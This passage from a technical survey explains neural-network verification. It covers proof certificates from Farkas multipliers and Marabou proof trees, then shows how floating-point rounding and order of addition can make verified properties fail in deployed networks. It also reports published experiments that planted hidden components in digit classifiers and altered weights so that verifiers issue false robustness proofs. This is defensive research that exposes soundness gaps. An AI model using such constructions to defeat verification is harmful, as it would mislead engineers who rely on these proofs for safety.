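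In this example, the size of the contradiction equals the margin. On region B, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.001. On region C, they give 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, and x = 4/3 is a solution.

The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers, and a certificate can still work if they are slightly wrong. With 2.99 instead of 3, the sum for region A is −0.01x ≤ −0.113, which requires x ≥ 11.3 and so still contradicts x ≤ 1.3. If the checker uses fractions, no rounding error in the solver can make it accept a false proof.

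Marabou combines these certificates into a *proof tree* that records every split. For region A, the tree can be very small:

- If h₁ is inactive, the margin is 1, and a violation would require 1 ≤ 0.
- If h₁ is active, the multipliers 3 and 1 give the contradiction above.

The checker confirms that the branches cover both phases and that each branch ends in a contradiction. Larger trees also contain *lemmas*, which are bounds that the solver derived from a ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 2, its output is also at most 2. Each lemma needs its own multipliers to prove the bound it starts from.

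When Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz introduced this proof-production method in 2022, they reported that Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases on an aircraft collision avoidance system, with minimal overhead. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features and not, for instance, with parallel solving. A more precise, formally verified proof checker was under development at the time.

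A large search also produces a large certificate. The certificate for the drone controller that α,β-CROWN verified with 1.1 billion subproblems would need about as many entries, unless the tool can merge them. At 100 bytes each, the entries would take up 110 gigabytes. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "verified" answers as a long-term goal of the competition. Such a rule would have required ACT to provide proofs for its 200 answers on vision transformers.

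### Certificates for smooth activations

Those transformers contain softmax, so linear multipliers alone would not be enough. A certificate for a sigmoid network would need three further parts:

- a list of intervals that together cover each unit's possible inputs
- two lines for each interval, one below the curve and one above it
- a proof that the curve really lies between them

The last part is new, but it involves only one variable at a time. Suppose a unit's input z lies in [0, 1]. Sigmoid bends downwards there, so it lies below its tangent at 0 and above any line that joins two points on or below the curve:

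1/2 + 0.231·z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 1/2 + z/4.

To confirm the lower line, the checker has to show that σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is at least 0.731, which it can do with fractions. The sum 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + … + 1/40,320 is slightly above e⁻¹ because its terms alternate in sign and never grow in size. It is about 0.36788, so σ(1) ≥ 0.73105. Once the checker has confirmed all the lines, Farkas multipliers can finish the proof as before.

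LinSyn uses dReal to check individual linear bounds on activation functions, and Gao, Kong and Clarke have extracted proofs from dReal that justify steps of this kind. A network verifier could therefore attach a small proof to each bound and reuse that proof wherever the same interval occurs.

If the smallest margin is positive, such a certificate always exists, because finitely many narrow intervals bring the lines close enough to the curve. A certificate for "δ-sat" is much shorter, since it needs only the returned input and a calculation showing that the margin there is at most δ, with every rounding error directed upwards.

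## Does a verdict hold in floating-point arithmetic?

A certificate confirmed with exact fractions is a proof about the network over the real numbers. But a computer running the network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, and a property can hold for one function and fail for the other.

This happens in the small network near x = 4/3. Where both ReLUs are active, its scores are s₀ = 4x and s₁ = x + 4. Let x ≈ 1.33333325 be the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 4/3. The exact margin there is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so class 1 has the higher score throughout the region [−1, x] and "verified" is the correct answer. But near 5.33, 32-bit numbers are 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The exact value of s₁ lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to the one that equals s₀. The deployed network therefore computes a tie, which is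 a violation under the strict convention.

The order of addition also affects the result. Just above 16,777,216, 32-bit arithmetic can represent only every second whole number. If a program adds

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

from left to right, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the result is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

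Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, point out that the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different processors, and even in repeated runs on the same one.

Activation functions can also lose properties that verifiers rely on. Interval bounds assume that an activation never decreases. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. If a verifier evaluates the 32-bit function only at the ends of [14, 15.0000029], the resulting interval excludes the value at 15. For functions such as the exponential, the result also depends on which math library the program uses.

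Rounding can also remove a violation. Manino and colleagues translated competition queries into C programs and checked 208 queries for which verifiers had found counterexamples. For two of these, none of the recorded counterexamples violated the property in the C program.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact output over the real numbers, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. A single input may have several such outputs if the order of addition can vary.

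Outward rounding protects a verifier from its own rounding errors but does not guarantee practical soundness. If a verifier bounds the sum above by cancelling the large numbers first, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that a program adding from left to right computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed program's output if the verifier uses the same order of addition, precision and rounding rule as the program. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find one that gives the lowest or highest result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

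They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN is built. Each verifier analysed versions of a handwritten-digit classifier with a hidden component that changed the network's answers when the precision or the order of addition was different. The networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the component inactive and 0.11% with it active. A verifier passed if it proved none of the first 100 test images robust.

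| What activates the hidden component | Configurations that failed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| a different precision | 10 |
| many different orders of addition | 0 |
| fewer orders | 6 |
| very few orders | 10 |

Small changes in how the network was run activated the component. In one setup, the network that reacted to many different orders was 98.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time but 0.11% accurate in batches of ten. The network that reacted to very few orders behaved normally in all eight setups tested, so the failures in the last row concern possible but unobserved outputs.

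Jia and Rinard had already found false proofs from two verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). Szász and colleagues built their networks to mislead, so their results don't measure how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. But they show that a proof over the real numbers does not protect against someone who can alter the weights and knows how the network will run.

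### Leaving a margin for rounding

A δ-complete verifier doesn't close this gap, because its tolerance doesn't guarantee room for rounding error. "Verified" means only that F is above 0, not that it is above δ. For example, with δ = 0.01, a verifier may correctly verify region B, where the smallest margin is 0.001. Some procedures prove a slightly stronger bound (the grid procedure shows that F is above δ/8), but δ-completeness doesn't require this.

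To account for rounding, we need a number ρ such that the computed margin differs from F by at most ρ at every input the program can receive from the region. If F is above ρ throughout the region, the computed margin is positive at all of those inputs. We can use any verifier to check that F is above ρ by lowering the bias of the required class by ρ, which makes the margin F − ρ.

A δ-complete verifier is then guaranteed to return "verified" only if the smallest margin of the original network is above ρ + δ, so making δ much smaller than ρ gains very little.

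To estimate ρ, suppose, as in the previous section, that one output is a 32-bit sum of 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100. Each product goes through at most 1,000 roundings, one for the multiplication and up to 999 for the additions, and each rounding changes a number by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its size, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The output can therefore be wrong by about 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 0.006.

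The margin is the difference between two such scores. If their errors point in opposite directions, ρ has to be 0.012, which is 12,000 times as large as a tolerance of δ = 10⁻⁶. Precision matters a great deal:

| Arithmetic | Largest relative error per operation | Error bound for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 63 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.006 |
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

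These bounds hold for every order of addition, because each product goes through at most 1,000 roundings in any order. We therefore don't need to find the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is hard. However, the margin may be larger than the worst order requires.

### Why the bounds are pessimistic

The bound of 0.006 assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and shifts the sum in the same direction. In practice, rounding errors vary in size and sign, so many cancel. If they were independent and random, the total error would grow roughly with the square root of the number of operations, and the typical error here would be at least thirty times smaller than the bound.

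*Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) finds that error bounds with a small probability of failing are typically about 100 times tighter than bounds that always hold. Yao and colleagues measured the differences between graphics processors directly, and for transformers the resulting thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds.

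Worst-case analysis is also pessimistic because it covers inputs that hardly ever occur, as *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) points out. But a robustness proof has to cover those inputs, since an attacker may choose one of them. An engineer can use a measured or probabilistic bound to estimate the rounding error, but using it as ρ turns the proof into a statistical claim.

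The bounds also grow with depth, as the tolerances in a δ-weakened query do. If every layer adds an error of up to 0.006 and can triple earlier errors, the bound after ten layers is about 177, far more than the margin of a typical classifier.

### A certifier that includes rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds these rounding bounds to a very simple verifier. In exact arithmetic, if the margin F has Lipschitz constant K, it can fall by at most K·ε within distance ε of an input x, so the network is robust there if F(x) > K·ε.

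No Lipschitz constant can cover rounding as well, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount even between neighbouring inputs. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately. Let F̂ be the margin computed in floating-point arithmetic, E₁ a bound on its rounding error at x, and E₂ a bound on its rounding error anywhere within distance ε. The argument has three steps:

1. The exact margin at x is at least F̂(x) − E₁.
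2. The exact margin at any input within distance ε is at least F̂(x) − E₁ − K·ε.
3. The computed margin at that input is at least F̂(x) − E₁ − K·ε − E₂.

If the last number is above 0 for every competing class, the deployed network is robust. The certifier also has to show that no intermediate result overflows, since the error bounds would not apply after that.

Murray tested whether a certifier without these bounds gives false proofs in practice. For three ordinary networks, a search found false proofs only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the distances normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while accuracy hardly changed. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For small colour photographs,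 the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. The table shows how many test inputs it certified on ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Data | Ignoring rounding | With worst-case bounds | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST, 62 classes) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
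| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The last column uses an extra run of the network at x in 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit rounding error in the last hidden layer at x is at most the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results plus a tiny bound on the 64-bit error. The sizes of the hidden values in the 64-bit run also tighten the bounds for nearby inputs, and the result is still a proof, unlike a probabilistic bound.

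The network for photographs loses far more certificates than the network for letters and digits, although both have the same hidden layers. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector, while the term K·ε grows with the distance ε. The photographs have larger input vectors, and Murray certified them for a smaller distance, so rounding takes up a larger share of the required margin.

The check takes a few milliseconds per input, but it is incomplete. It never splits the region, and a loose K can make it reject a robust input. In principle, a branch-and-bound verifier could take ρ from the same rounding bounds, and a loose K would make it miss fewer proofs.

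Murray's theory covers ReLU, which adds no rounding error, but not sigmoid or tanh, because the library functions that compute them round their results. Covering them would require a proven error bound for the library used. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been formally verified.

### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that will run, rather than a formula with an allowance for rounding. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can translate a C program into constraints on the bits of its variables. They then search for an input that violates the property, using the same rounding rules as the program.

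Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 programs with 450 true properties and 462 false ones. They established the right answers by running some functions on every possible 32-bit input, building other programs so that the answer followed from their design, and reusing known counterexamples. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | False proofs | False violations |
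|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors were false violations, which a user can detect by running the program on the reported input. PeSCo's ten false proofs are more serious because the user has no input to check.

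Many of the false violations came from programs that call mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code the tools did not have. Supplying that code removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on these programs. But it also gave the tools more code to analyse, and CBMC reached a verdict on 57 programs, down from 169.

The main obstacle is size. On average, a tool correctly settled 42% of the programs that contained a single layer with 2 to 10 entries, but only 3% of those with a small trained controller, whose hidden layers have at most 256 units. Progress has also been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, a tool the researchers help develop, gave 162 correct answers. The 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect answers, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect.

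### Why finite arithmetic is decidable but still hard

A deployed network can receive only finitely many inputs, because each input value is stored in a fixed number of bits. If every run finishes and the same input always gives the same output, a program can decide any robustness query by running the network on every input in the region. This works for sigmoid as well as ReLU and does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture. A margin of exactly 0 causes no difficulty, because a computer can tell whether two stored numbers are equal.

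Such a search is practical for the small network, because region C contains about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers and a computer can test them all. The handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels and may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, a pixel can take up to 51 values. That gives up to about 10¹³³⁹ images, which is too many to test.

*Quantised* networks store numbers with few bits, often eight, so that they need less memory and run faster. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that verifying them can be PSPACE-hard when properties can refer to individual bits of the output. They attribute the extra difficulty to the quantised networks.

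Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, instead attribute it to the language in which the properties are written. But they also prove that if the network's weights are already stored in the format in which it runs, the problem is only NP-complete, even for properties about individual bits. As with real arithmetic, a violating input is then a short certificate that can be checked by running the network once.

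The PSPACE result applies when the query states the number of bits separately. A query can then specify 1,000,000 bits in only seven digits, but an input with that many bits is far too long to be a short hint. Bit-level properties and a separately stated precision therefore both contribute to the extra difficulty.

Alsmann and colleagues also state that the problem remains NP-complete when the precision is specified separately, provided the properties are linear. Their proof relies on a theorem about exact linear programs. A network that rounds is not exactly linear, even when every ReLU's phase is fixed, so the proof appears to have a gap.

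For formats with 8 to 64 bits, this distinction hardly matters, and the practical difficulty is the number of cases to check. Verifying the original network doesn't avoid this work, because the result may not carry over to the quantised one. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) cites work by Giacobbe and colleagues showing that verdicts for quantised networks can differ greatly from those for their real and floating-point counterparts.

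### Fixed-point arithmetic

Many quantised networks use *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole numbers divided by a fixed power of two. Szász and colleagues mention this format as a possible way to achieve practical soundness because its rounding error has a known limit.

In a fixed-point format with 16 binary digits after the point, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻¹⁶ apart. Adding two such numbers is exact as long as the result fits into the format, so the order of addition does not matter. Only multiplication needs rounding, and rounding to the nearest number changes a product by at most 2⁻¹⁷, however large the product is. A sum of 1,000 products is therefore wrong by at most 0.0076. If the program keeps all the digits of the products and rounds only the final sum, the error is at most 0.0000076.

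These limits can supply ρ just as the floating-point bounds do. If the original weights do not fit the format, we must either verify the network with the rounded weights or include the error from rounding them in ρ.

The program must also avoid overflow. Suppose the largest number in the format is 127 and larger results are replaced by 127. Then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when evaluated from left to right, but 100 if the program subtracts first. A verifier must therefore either prove that every intermediate result fits or follow the program's order exactly.

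In the small network, all weights and biases are whole numbers, so 16-digit fixed-point arithmetic computes both scores without rounding. The largest input in region C that this format can represent is 87,381/65,536, where the margin is 1/65,536. The deployed network therefore satisfies the property at every input it can receive from region C. Over the real numbers, the same query has a violation at 4/3, which the format cannot represent.
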